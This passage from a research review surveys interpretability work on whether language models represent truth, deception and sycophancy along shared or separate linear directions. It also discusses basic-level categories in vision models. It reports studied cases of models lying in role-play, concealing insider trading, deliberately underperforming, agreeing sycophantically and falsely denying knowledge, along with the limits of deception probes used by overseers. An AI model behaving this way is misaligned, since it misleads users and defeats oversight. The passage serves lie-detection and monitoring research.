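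A middle layer need not correspond to a middle level of meaning. Du and colleagues also measured what share of the five best matches belonged to the same broad category as the correct photograph, such as animals, food or vehicles. This share kept rising with depth, while accuracy in identifying the exact photograph peaked in the middle layers and then fell. When someone had looked at a photograph of an ostrich, the middle layer ranked the ostrich first, but its other matches included a baby's crib and a table, which also have thin legs. The final layer returned mostly animals, such as sheep, pigeons and dogs.

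Middle layers therefore seem to do well because they combine category with shape and texture. The experiment included no categories between "animal" and the individual photograph, so it can't show whether "dog" has any advantage over "animal" or "beagle".

### The level people name first

The idea that people favour a middle level of meaning comes from Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*. They observed that attributes cluster. For example, creatures with feathers usually have wings, and creatures with fur usually don't. They argued that the most useful categories follow these clusters, and called the level of those categories the basic level.

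They made this more precise with cue validity, which measures how well an attribute predicts a category. For a whole category $c$, they add up the values for all the attributes $a$ that its members share:

$$V(c) = \sum_{a} P(c \mid a)$$

Any one attribute predicts a broader category at least as well as a narrower one, because every car is also a vehicle. But members of a broad category share few attributes, so there are few terms to add. Students who listed and judged attributes agreed on 1 for vehicles, an average of 11.7 for cars, buses and trucks, and 16.8 for narrower kinds such as sports cars. Suppose each attribute of cars predicts "car" 60% of the time, while each attribute of sports cars predicts "sports car" only 20% of the time, because other cars have it too. The totals are then at most 1 for "vehicle", about 7.0 for "car" and 3.4 for "sports car". The percentages are invented,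 but they show how the total can peak at the middle level, much as Lindeberg's normalized response peaks at an intermediate blur.

Rosch and colleagues looked for this middle level in a dozen experiments. The first two rows below are for furniture, and the others are averages over six groups of everyday objects.

| Measure | "Furniture" | "Chair" | "Kitchen chair" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attributes in common | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
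| Body movements in common when using the object | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Correctly locating a partly hidden picture after hearing its name | 69% | 90% | 88% |
| Time to confirm that a picture fits a name | 591 ms | 535 ms | 659 ms |

Most of these measures rise sharply from the broad level to the middle one and then flatten out. Only the timing shows a clear advantage for the middle level over the narrow one. Children also grasp the middle level early. Three-year-olds were asked to pick the two pictures out of three that showed the same kind of thing. They were right 99% of the time when the matching pictures both showed, say, cats, but only 55% when they showed two different kinds of animal.

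Rosch and colleagues had expected "maple", "trout" and "eagle" to be basic, partly because anthropologists had found that plant names at this level tend to appear first in a language. In the experiments with students, "tree", "fish" and "bird" behaved like the basic level instead. The researchers wondered whether a fish specialist would have answered differently.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested this with 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience. Outside their own field, they named pictures at the level of "dog" or "bird" 76% of the time. Birdwatchers named birds by species 74% of the time, and dog experts named dogs by breed 40% of the time. In their own fields, both groups confirmed species or breed names about as quickly as "bird" or "dog". Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the groups differed because birdwatchers practise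 identifying species, while dog experts mostly train, groom or breed one or two kinds of dog.

Tanaka and Taylor disagree with the common description of this as a downward shift of the basic level. They argue that "dog" is still the broadest level at which the animals look alike, even for an expert, and that expertise makes the narrower level easier to access. The disagreement is about whether "basic level" means the level people use most readily or the level at which objects share a shape. These are usually the same, but they can differ for experts, and the preferred name then depends on what someone knows and needs to do.

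The preferred level can also vary within one person's categories. Tanaka and Taylor cite experiments in which people confirmed "penguin" faster than "bird", because penguins look so unlike other birds. They also cite research on the Tzeltal Maya, who identify common plants at the level of "oak" where Rosch's students would have said "tree".

### What vision-language models call things

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) asked whether models that take both images and text share this preference. They tested Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct (11 billion parameters) and Molmo 7B-D on 28,250 photographs, 50 from each of 565 categories in the Ecoset collection. They prompted each model to describe the main subject in minimal words, and counted a reply as basic-level if it contained the name of the photograph's category.

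In a second test, the prompt told the model to name the kind of expert who would study the object, to claim to be one, and then to describe the object.

| Replies containing the basic-level word | Llama | Molmo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary prompt | 60% | 52% |
| Expert prompt | 54% | 49% |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer the basic level and shift away from it as human experts do. The drop under the expert prompt is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported test statistics of 77 and 17 are too high, but recalculating them from the paper's counts still gives about 14 and 7.

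The drop is harder to interpret. Sawyer and colleagues treat every reply without the category word as broader or narrower than the basic level, but such a reply could also contain a synonym or a mistake. "Sports car" contains "car", so a narrow description can count as basic. With the expert prompt, introducing the expert also uses up part of a 30-token limit, which may have cut some descriptions short. Only sorting the replies by level would show how many of the lost matches became more specific.

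They also report that models, like people, use basic-level words more for living things than for other objects. By their counts, under the ordinary prompt, Llama used basic-level words for 63% of the photographs of living things and 59% of those of other objects. Molmo's rates were 54% and 51%. The 50 photographs in a category aren't independent, because if a model never uses the word "antelope", all 50 antelope photographs lower the rate for living things. The comparison is effectively between 204 categories and 361, so gaps of three or four points could easily come from the choice of categories. Under the expert prompt, Molmo's gap disappeared.

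### Vision or vocabulary?

Any preference the models have for "dog" may only reflect how people write. Captions usually use "dog", so a model trained to predict them will use it too, whatever its internal categories are. The prompt's request for minimal words also favours short names over ones like "golden retriever". Ecoset's designers also chose its categories partly by how often people use the category names.

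Text contains plenty of information about which names are basic. In *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020) trained a classifier to find basic-level concepts in WordNet without images. It used properties such as a word's length, number of meanings and frequency in books, and how many narrower concepts fall under it. On 518 hand-labelled concepts, the classifier identified the basic level accurately within one subject area, but less accurately across areas.

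The expert prompt is also poor evidence about vision. In both models, a separate encoder processes the image without access to the prompt, so asking the model to play an expert can change how the language model uses the image but not how the encoder represents it. Tanaka and Taylor's experts, by contrast, had spent years learning to tell breeds or species apart.

Vocabulary can't fully explain why people prefer the basic level. Three-year-olds in Rosch's study sorted the basic-level pictures almost perfectly but could give the right name only 65% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor also cite experiments with artificial categories, in which people still favoured the basic level when its names were no shorter or more common than the others. Researchers could run a similar experiment on models by teaching them invented names of equal length and frequency for all three levels, then checking whether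 they learn the middle-level names faster.

An older experiment comes close to testing vision on its own. In *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, Wang and Cottrell (2015) trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on 308 basic-level categories before training it on the usual 1,000 narrower ones from ImageNet. They measured how often the right answer was among its top five guesses.

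| Training before the 1,000 categories | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 80.13% |
| The same 1,000 categories | 81.16% |
| 305 random categories from the same tree | 81.17% |
| Basic level, new output layer | 81.48% |
| Basic level, output layer copied to narrower categories | 82.14% |

About half of the two-point gain comes from training for longer. Learning the basic level first adds only 0.3 points if the output layer is then reinitialized. The rest appears when each breed's output weights are initialized with those for "dog". Wang and Cottrell did not run a control that copied weights from equally broad but arbitrary groups, so the experiment doesn't show that the basic level is better than any other sensible coarse grouping.

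Basic-level categories don't all sit at the same depth in the ImageNet tree. To select the 308, online workers therefore had to judge every category in the tree individually, and the researchers settled some disagreements by hand. Counting up from the bottom, "wolf" is at height 2, "dog" at 5 and "fish" at 9. A single cut across the tree would be too broad in some places and too narrow in others, and the same is likely true of any single dictionary size.

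### Latents in vision models

SAEs show the categories inside a vision model more directly, but Gorton's work on InceptionV1 covers only early layers, where the features are edges, curves and textures. Earlier researchers had found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, with gaps between the angles. Gorton found latents that fill several of these gaps. The angle of a curve is continuous, so these latents look more like sections of a range than levels in a hierarchy.

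One neuron does divide by level. It responds to boundaries, more strongly when one side is fur, and the SAE appears to separate it into a latent for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries at the same angle. Both latents respond to structures of the same spatial size, but the second is narrower in meaning, so spatial scale and generality already differ well below the level of whole objects. Gorton presents these as early examples and did not compare the latents with a taxonomy.

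Grandien and colleagues tested hierarchies of latents in CLIP and DINOv2, but did not test whether the middle of a hierarchy is special. CLIP is also poorly suited to testing for a preference independent of words, because it learned from captions.

An SAE could favour a middle level for much the same reason that Rosch's students did. The first latent for a category reduces the squared error by roughly the category's frequency times the squared length of what its members share. Suppose that animals appear in 40% of images and share a part with squared length 0.1, dogs appear in 10% and share 0.6, and beagles appear in 0.5% and share 0.9. The reductions are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.0045, so "dog" gets the first latent. If animals shared 0.2 instead, the reduction for "animal" would be 0.08, and it would get the first latent. Frequency alone always favours the broader category in images, since every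 picture of a dog is also a picture of an animal.

The result would therefore depend on the training data and on what the model had learned to distinguish. ImageNet has 118 dog categories among its 1,000, so a network trained on those labels gets far more practice with breeds than most people do. It may be closer to Tanaka and Taylor's dog experts than to their novices.

DINOv2 is a better test because it learned from images alone. Researchers could measure how similar its activations are within each category, and how different they are from those of neighbouring categories, at every level of a taxonomy. A peak at the level of "dog", "chair" and "car" could not come from captions. Researchers would then need to intervene on that level to test whether the model relies on it more than on the levels above and below.

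## Is truthfulness one representation or many?

Nobody has shown that vision models represent objects at one preferred level, even though people largely agree on what the levels are. Researchers have tested truthfulness more directly because many want to build lie detectors. A single probe can detect every kind of lie only if the model represents all lies in a common way.

### The dispute

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) trained linear probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and on false counterparts. The resulting directions carried over to other topics and sentence structures, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked that such a direction comes from the model and not from the probe. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four types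 of probe perfectly separated true from false statements about animals. When the model's weights were replaced with random ones, the AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

Other studies suggest that truthfulness has many representations. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether Qwen 2.5 7B had answered correctly. The probes transferred well between sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly to biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines transferred better. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) also found that probes for a model's errors do not transfer to tasks that need different skills. In two small models, *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) measured cosines below 0.15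 between the directions for science questions, biology questions and questions about popular misconceptions.

Azizian and colleagues use a loose threshold when they call probe directions with cosines under 0.5 nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, and many of the probes may therefore overlap considerably.

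The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Marks and Tegmark gave the model finished statements and labelled each one true or false. Azizian and Orgad, with their colleagues, labelled the model's own answers right or wrong. A probe can predict a wrong answer from signs that the question was hard, without detecting that the answer is false. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that signals of whether an answer is right reach the activations by two routes, one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one that uses the answer alone. Probes trained on different tasks could easily differ in how much they rely on each route.

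### How a shared direction can fail to transfer

Negation shows that two probes can fail on each other's data even when a shared direction exists. Suppose that truth shifts the activation of an affirmative statement by $g + p$ and that of a negated statement by $g - p$, where $g$ and $p$ are perpendicular. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction $g + p$. On negated statements, it sees a shift of

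$$(g + p) \cdot (g - p) = \|g\|^2 - \|p\|^2$$

If $p$ is longer than $g$, this is negative, and the probe ranks false statements above true ones. But the shift along $g$ is $\|g\|^2$ in both cases, so a probe along $g$ works for both. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found a plane of this kind, with one direction for truth in general and another whose relation to truth depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is negated.

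Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If the two shifts are equally long, $p$ is about 1.6 times as long as $g$. Someone with only the two separate probes would see opposed directions and a complete failure to transfer, and might wrongly conclude that the model has no common truth direction.

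The relative importance of $g$ and $p$ also changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity direction $p$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, while the general direction $g$ explained 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and $g$ dominated by the middle layers. Probes trained on affirmative statements were almost exactly backwards on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, then recovered. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a transition in the model's processing.

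This complicates Bao and colleagues' argument that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, where the general and polarity directions are about equal. The probes might have transferred better at a later layer of that model.

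### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are partly right. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that apply to all kinds of statements to those that apply to only one.

They tested it on five kinds of truth: definitional truths such as "A triangle has three sides", empirical facts about the world, logical truths, facts about fiction, and judgements about whether an action is wrong. For all but the ethical judgements, they had a language model write true claims and then make them false in varied ways, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "not". They also included their sets of sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies and three older tests of deception, in which models conceal insider trading, deliberately underperform, or lie while playing a role.

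The main probes used the average activation over the model's reply at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Each dataset | The same dataset | above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

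Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred among the five kinds of truth, so those transfer scores are slightly inflated. This selection doesn't explain why the probes did so much worse on the two kinds of lying.

In the expectation-inverted set, a true statement counts as the lie, so a probe for literal truth should get almost everything backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A probe for honesty in context should score near 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither. In the other direction, reversing the probe's output turns the score of 0.28 into 0.72, so that probe has picked up some literal truth with the sign reversed.

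The sycophancy result is more surprising. The model agrees with the user in both the lies and their honest counterparts, so a probe has to detect that only the lies conflict with the model's belief. The results were much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Every sycophantic lie in that version is also a false answer, so a general detector of falsehood should have caught it.

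But the reply in these cases is something like "I believe the best answer is (D)", which can be judged true or false only with the science question and its four options, while most of the other training statements can be judged by themselves. A set of wrong answers to the same questions, without any biography, would show how much of the failure is due to sycophancy. Bao and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements do transfer to exam questions from the same source, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

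Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best single probe. They infer that a general direction exists and that probes trained on one dataset fail to find it. This direction cannot represent literal truth, because true statements count as honest in most of the datasets but as lies in the expectation-inverted one. It might represent honesty in context, or it might combine several directions, like the dog detector that adds up a direction for every breed.

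Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all their tasks, and it performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They took this as evidence that the directions are nearly orthogonal, reasoning that overlapping probes would interfere with one another. But seven copies of the same probe add up to a probe with the same direction, so the success of joint training is compatible with one direction or with seven.

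A better test is to leave a task out of training. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. No weighted combination of the six tasks' probes matched it either. But Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who trained on more than 40 datasets and got robust transfer to new tasks. Seven tasks may be too few, though Ying and colleagues acknowledge that detecting sycophantic lies reliably still requires examples of them in training.

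### Comparing directions

Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor measure of whether they agree. Activations in their data vary mainly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights in the other dimensions can be large and hardly affect its scores, but they still change the cosine.

Suppose that two probes share a direction $s$ and each has its own irrelevant part, so that $w_A = s + 3n_A$ and $w_B = s + 3n_B$, with all these directions perpendicular and of length 1. Their cosine is only 0.1. If the data have a variance of 1 along $s$ and 0.0001 along the others, the two probes nevertheless give almost identical scores. The covariance-weighted cosine takes this into account:

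$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. In the example, the result is 0.999.

Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For instance, the definitional and empirical directions had an ordinary cosine near zero, but one probe scored 0.99 on the other's data. This is a serious objection to counting truth representations by ordinary cosines, as Azizian, Armstrong and their colleagues did.

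The figure of 98% is less of a discovery than it seems, because the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, so its scores nearly reproduce the correct labels. The weighted cosine is therefore close to the correlation between the other probe's scores and the correct labels, which is another measure of how well that probe transfers. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues note this problem in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). In their own data, where the groups were families of role-play questions, the weighted cosine again did better than the ordinary one, but by less (67% compared with 41%).

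### Many directions or one redundant one?

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues removed information in stages. They trained a probe on all the datasets, projected its direction out of the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction had an accuracy of between 0.85 and 1.00 on every dataset, and the next four also worked across all of them. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets. Finally, they trained probes on each dataset alone and found directions that were accurate there but close to chance elsewhere. (The main text and the appendix disagree about how many directions they removed for the smaller groups.)

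A single representation can produce several of these directions. Suppose that truth's only effect is to shift an activation by the vector $(2, 2)$, and that other features add random variation with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The best probe gives more weight to the second axis, which varies less, and points along $(1, 4)$, with an AUROC of 0.999. Projecting out that direction leaves part of the shift in place, because the shift and the probe point in different directions. A second probe, along $(4, -1)$, still has an AUROC of 0.85. The two probes are perpendicular and both predict truth, even though the model has only one truth vector. Projecting out the shift itself lowers the AUROC to 0.5 in one step.

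Repeated projection therefore gives an upper estimate of the number of representations. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that projecting out one direction after another weakened the signal for deception without eliminating it. They consider this consistent with a partly distributed representation, but a single shift could produce a similar result.

Selective erasure is more informative. Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that changes the activations as little as possible while making a chosen label unreadable to any linear probe. It does this by making the average activations for true and false statements equal. If two kinds of truth were represented by the same vector, erasing one would also erase the other. But when they erased one of the five kinds, new probes trained on each of the others still worked almost perfectly on their own kind. So the five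 kinds are not all represented by exactly the same vector.

The representations of definitional and empirical truth may still be very similar. If their shifts differ slightly along an axis where activations barely vary, that small difference may be enough for an excellent probe. The erasure experiment rules out a single shared representation but doesn't measure how far apart the representations are.

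### Is there a middle level of truth?

After erasure, the retrained probes still transferred well to some datasets but failed on others, depending on which kind of truth had been erased. Ying and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how widely the model shares its truth directions. Their study is the most direct attempt so far to find a middle level for truthfulness.

They imagine that every possible group $c$ of datasets has a subspace that its members share and no other dataset uses, with a capacity $d_c$. A probe trained on dataset $A$ relies on that subspace by an amount $w_{A,c}$, which can't exceed $d_c$. The model for how far the probe's AUROC on dataset $B$ exceeds chance is

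$$P(A, B) \approx \sum_{c\,:\,A, B \in c} w_{A,c}$$

Erasing dataset $E$ removes every group that includes $E$ from the sum. They then fitted the capacities to the measured scores, penalizing total capacity to keep the number of active groups small. The largest capacities went to groups of three to six datasets, such as one made up of ethical, definitional and logical truth.

Most of the capacity would fall in this apparent middle level even if it were spread over the groups at random, because most possible groups are of that size. Ten datasets can form 1,023 groups, of which 792, or 77%, have three to six members. (With eight datasets it would be 82%.) The penalty also favors wide sharing, since a subspace shared by five datasets can help explain 25 scores but is penalized as one, while a subspace used by a single dataset helps explain only that dataset's score on itself.

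The absence of much fully general capacity is also weak evidence, because the fit uses only probes trained on one dataset at a time, and Ying and colleagues argue that such probes can miss a general direction. Their staged removal found five directions that worked on every dataset. AUROC is also a poor measure of capacity because it cannot exceed 1.0, so a dataset with one excellent direction would score the same as a dataset with ten.

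Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't identify a level like "dog". The groups overlap instead of forming a tree, and nobody has a name for what ethical, definitional and logical truth share but empirical truth lacks. The numbers also depend on which datasets the researchers include. If they split empirical truth into geography, history and chemistry, a direction shared by three datasets could become shared by five without any change in the model. The experiment is good evidence for partial sharing, but much weaker evidence that three to six is a natural size.

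### Steering with broad and narrow directions

Ying and colleagues also tested which directions affect a model's output. They used Llama 3.1 8B and about 1,000 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

Directions specific to one dataset raised this by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These results suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it, perhaps because they are combinations of the specific directions that cause the model's behavior.

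These effects are tiny. If the model had been ten times as likely to give the right answer as the wrong one, the specific directions would raise that ratio to about 10.5 and the general one would lower it to about 9.3. They barely helped when the model initially preferred the wrong answer. With changes this small, a comparison with random directions would be useful, but Ying and colleagues don't report one.

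The choice of test also matters, because many of the specific directions came from datasets of facts and the test consisted of factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even more than the general direction did. A direction seems to help when it matches the test, rather than simply because it is narrow. A fair comparison of broad and narrow directions would require steering the model while it is under pressure to lie and measuring whether it lies.

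Al Zami and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to play 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles, and used the difference between the average activations for the two sets of roles as a broad direction for deception. They then gave the model 27 scenarios with an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the direction cut the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, while random directions had no such effect. So a broad direction can change deceptive behaviour considerably, although the steered answers also took on the deceptive roles' style of speaking, which may have caused the change. A direction from an ordinary deception probe had no clear effect. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that directions good for detecting deception are not always good for controlling it.

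### How post-training moves sycophancy

Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a chat assistant. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B base models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth were also further apart in the chat versions.

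They propose that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is correlational, because post-training changes both the geometry and the behaviour, and nobody has moved the directions back together to see whether sycophancy falls. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only when they trained the probes with much stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights. Still, the result suggests that a concept's meaning doesn't fix its levels. After post-training, sycophantic lies are still a kind of lie, but a general truth probe is worse at detecting them than before.

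### Difficulty and instructions

Even within one topic, a truth direction may separate true from false only for easy statements. Poulis and colleagues wrote increasingly difficult statements about which countries cities are in. A probe trained on single facts worked well on negations and pairs of facts, but failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on lists of two cities did not fix this. The resulting probe scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Performance dropped at three cities, where the model has to count and can no longer just check whether both are in the right country. Performance on arithmetic statements declined similarly beyond a single operation.

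These results may reflect the models' abilities more than their concept of truth. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could classify the harder statements correctly. If a model can't count the German cities in a list, it hasn't computed a truth value for a truth direction to represent. Vicidomini found a related limit in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On common facts, a single axis did nearly as well as a full probe (0.938 compared with 0.989). On a mixture of two datasets, many of whose facts the model probably hadn't learned, the axis scored 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Most of that gap seems to come from mixing different material, because the gap was only 0.06 on the one dataset that Vicidomini also tested alone.

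Instructions also change the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. But probes trained on arithmetic transferred to facts better than before. For probes trained on two-step arithmetic, the average AUROC on simple facts rose from a weak score to 0.96. Without "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original, so the question alone doesn't produce the change. The comparison uses ordinary cosines, which can make directions look more different than they are, but the improved transfer doesn't depend on cosines. A model may represent truth more uniformly when it has to give a verdict than when it only reads a sentence.

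### Probes for deception

Overseers care more about deception than about false statements, and probes for deception also transfer unevenly. Researchers usually show a model the same facts under an honest and a dishonest system prompt, then train a probe to tell the two apart. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes scored above 0.96 on insider trading and deliberate underperformance in earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). With the same default prompts on Gemma 2 9B, the score on underperformance was only 0.518.

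They then trained probes with many pairs of prompts and tested them on ten deception datasets. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Using the best of 23 more specific pairs for each dataset, such as one about dishonesty under pressure, raised the average to 0.797. This is an upper bound, because they chose each pair by its score on the same dataset. Probes trained on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The model's activations therefore contain information about deception, but a general probe misses much of it.

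Good transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science perfectly in a small Qwen model. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt and every honest answer from a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording more strictly. In one dataset, Llama 3.3 70B replies that it does not know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it could answer it. A standard deception probe scored 0.12 on this dataset at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Checking the reply's text for a denial of knowledge scored 0.916 without using activations. They therefore compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the layer 40 probe's score fell to 0.779, and the directions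 from role-play scored about 0.72, no better than the best random directions.

A narrower direction, built by comparing questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial, did slightly better, scoring 0.793. It also beat random directions on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so even this direction may be responding to something other than the model's knowledge. A probe can also rank lies above honest answers without detecting them at a strict threshold. The layer 40 probe scored 0.936 on the full dataset, but with a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, it flagged none of the dataset's 139 lies.

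## At what granularity are other safety concepts represented?

A single detector can miss many cases of other safety concepts, as it can with deception. Overseers also want to know when a model is seeking power, flattering its users or reading a harmful request, and each of these covers many kinds of behaviour.

### Safety latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published a list of latents that might matter for safety, with short descriptions mostly written by Claude. The list has 22 from the dictionary of 1 million latents and many more from the dictionary of 34 million. An informal forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, looks in the larger dictionary for counterparts to the 22 and finds seven. The post only pairs the latents, so the last column below comes from comparing their labels.

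| Latent among 1 million | Match among 34 million | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Villains' plots to take over the world | Desire to seize power | Broader |
| Making weapons or drugs | Making drugs | Narrower |
| Crime of various kinds | Violence, crime, discrimination, sexual content and other offensive material | Broader |
| Risk of terrorism and other attacks | Terrorists or states acquiring weapons of mass destruction | Narrower |
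| Planning terrorist attacks | Explosives and terrorist tactics | New subject |
| Seeming harmless but being dangerous | Deceiving other people | New subject |
| Biological weapons | Biological weapons | None |

Concepts don't always become narrower in a larger dictionary. The latent for making weapons or drugs comes closest to ordinary feature splitting, since the larger dictionary also has latents for bomb-making and for how easily people can get weapons. But the split isn't clean, because another latent in the larger dictionary covers chemicals used for both drugs and explosives.

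The result also depends on which match one picks. The larger dictionary has a latent for world domination and supreme power, which the post leaves out. It fits the villains' plots better than the latent for the desire to seize power, and with that match the concept hardly changed. The larger dictionary also has at least eight latents for biological weapons, including ones for smallpox and accidental releases, although the concept looks stable in the table. Several of these latents have nearly interchangeable labels, so one can't tell from the labels how they differ.

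This evidence comes from one reader's comparison of labels, not of the latents' directions or the texts that activate them. The published lists also include only some of the latents. Templeton and colleagues found latents mainly by trying prompts on relevant subjects, so a latent missing from the list may still be in the dictionary. One commenter estimated an 80% chance of finding counterparts for at least some of the other 15. The post gives no match for phishing, but the larger dictionary's published list includes a latent for scam emails, which is a possible counterpart. This comparison can't establish the post's conclusion that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features.

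Its criticism of labels is stronger. People name a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly, but the latent may usually fire on something else. For example, the bridge is irrelevant to a typical text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent, according to Templeton and colleagues' own automatic score. An alarm based on a latent labelled "code error" could therefore go off mostly on correct code, and raising its threshold would make it miss some real errors.

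A useful latent can also have an unexpected label. When asked to forget a word, which it can't do, Claude claimed to have forgotten it. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When Templeton and colleagues held this latent at twice its usual maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Steering with a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. An overseer who looked only at narrower or broader versions of "deception" would have missed the conflict latent.

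### The parts of sycophancy

People use "sycophancy" both for agreeing with a user's mistakes and for excessive praise. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent these as one behaviour. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user gave no opinion. They then varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply praised the user. Agreeing with a false claim counted as sycophantic agreement, and agreeing with a true one as genuine agreement.

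Each behaviour's direction is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average activation without it. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose again from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with each of the other two at every layer.

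They also added each direction to the activations and measured how much each behaviour changed. The table gives averages over layers, in percentage points.

| Direction | Qwen3 30B: intended change | Qwen3 30B: largest side effect | Llama 3.1 8B: intended change | Llama 3.1 8B: largest side effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
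| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence against the idea that sycophancy is just too much agreement. It is weaker evidence that sycophantic agreement is a unit of its own, because two simpler features could produce the same results. Suppose that agreeing with the user shifts the activation by $A$ and disagreeing by $-A$, while a correct answer shifts it by $T$ and a wrong one by $-T$, with $A$ and $T$ perpendicular. If all four combinations are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to $A - T$ and the direction for genuine agreement to $A + T$. Their cosine is

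$$\frac{\|A\|^2 - \|T\|^2}{\|A\|^2 + \|T\|^2}$$

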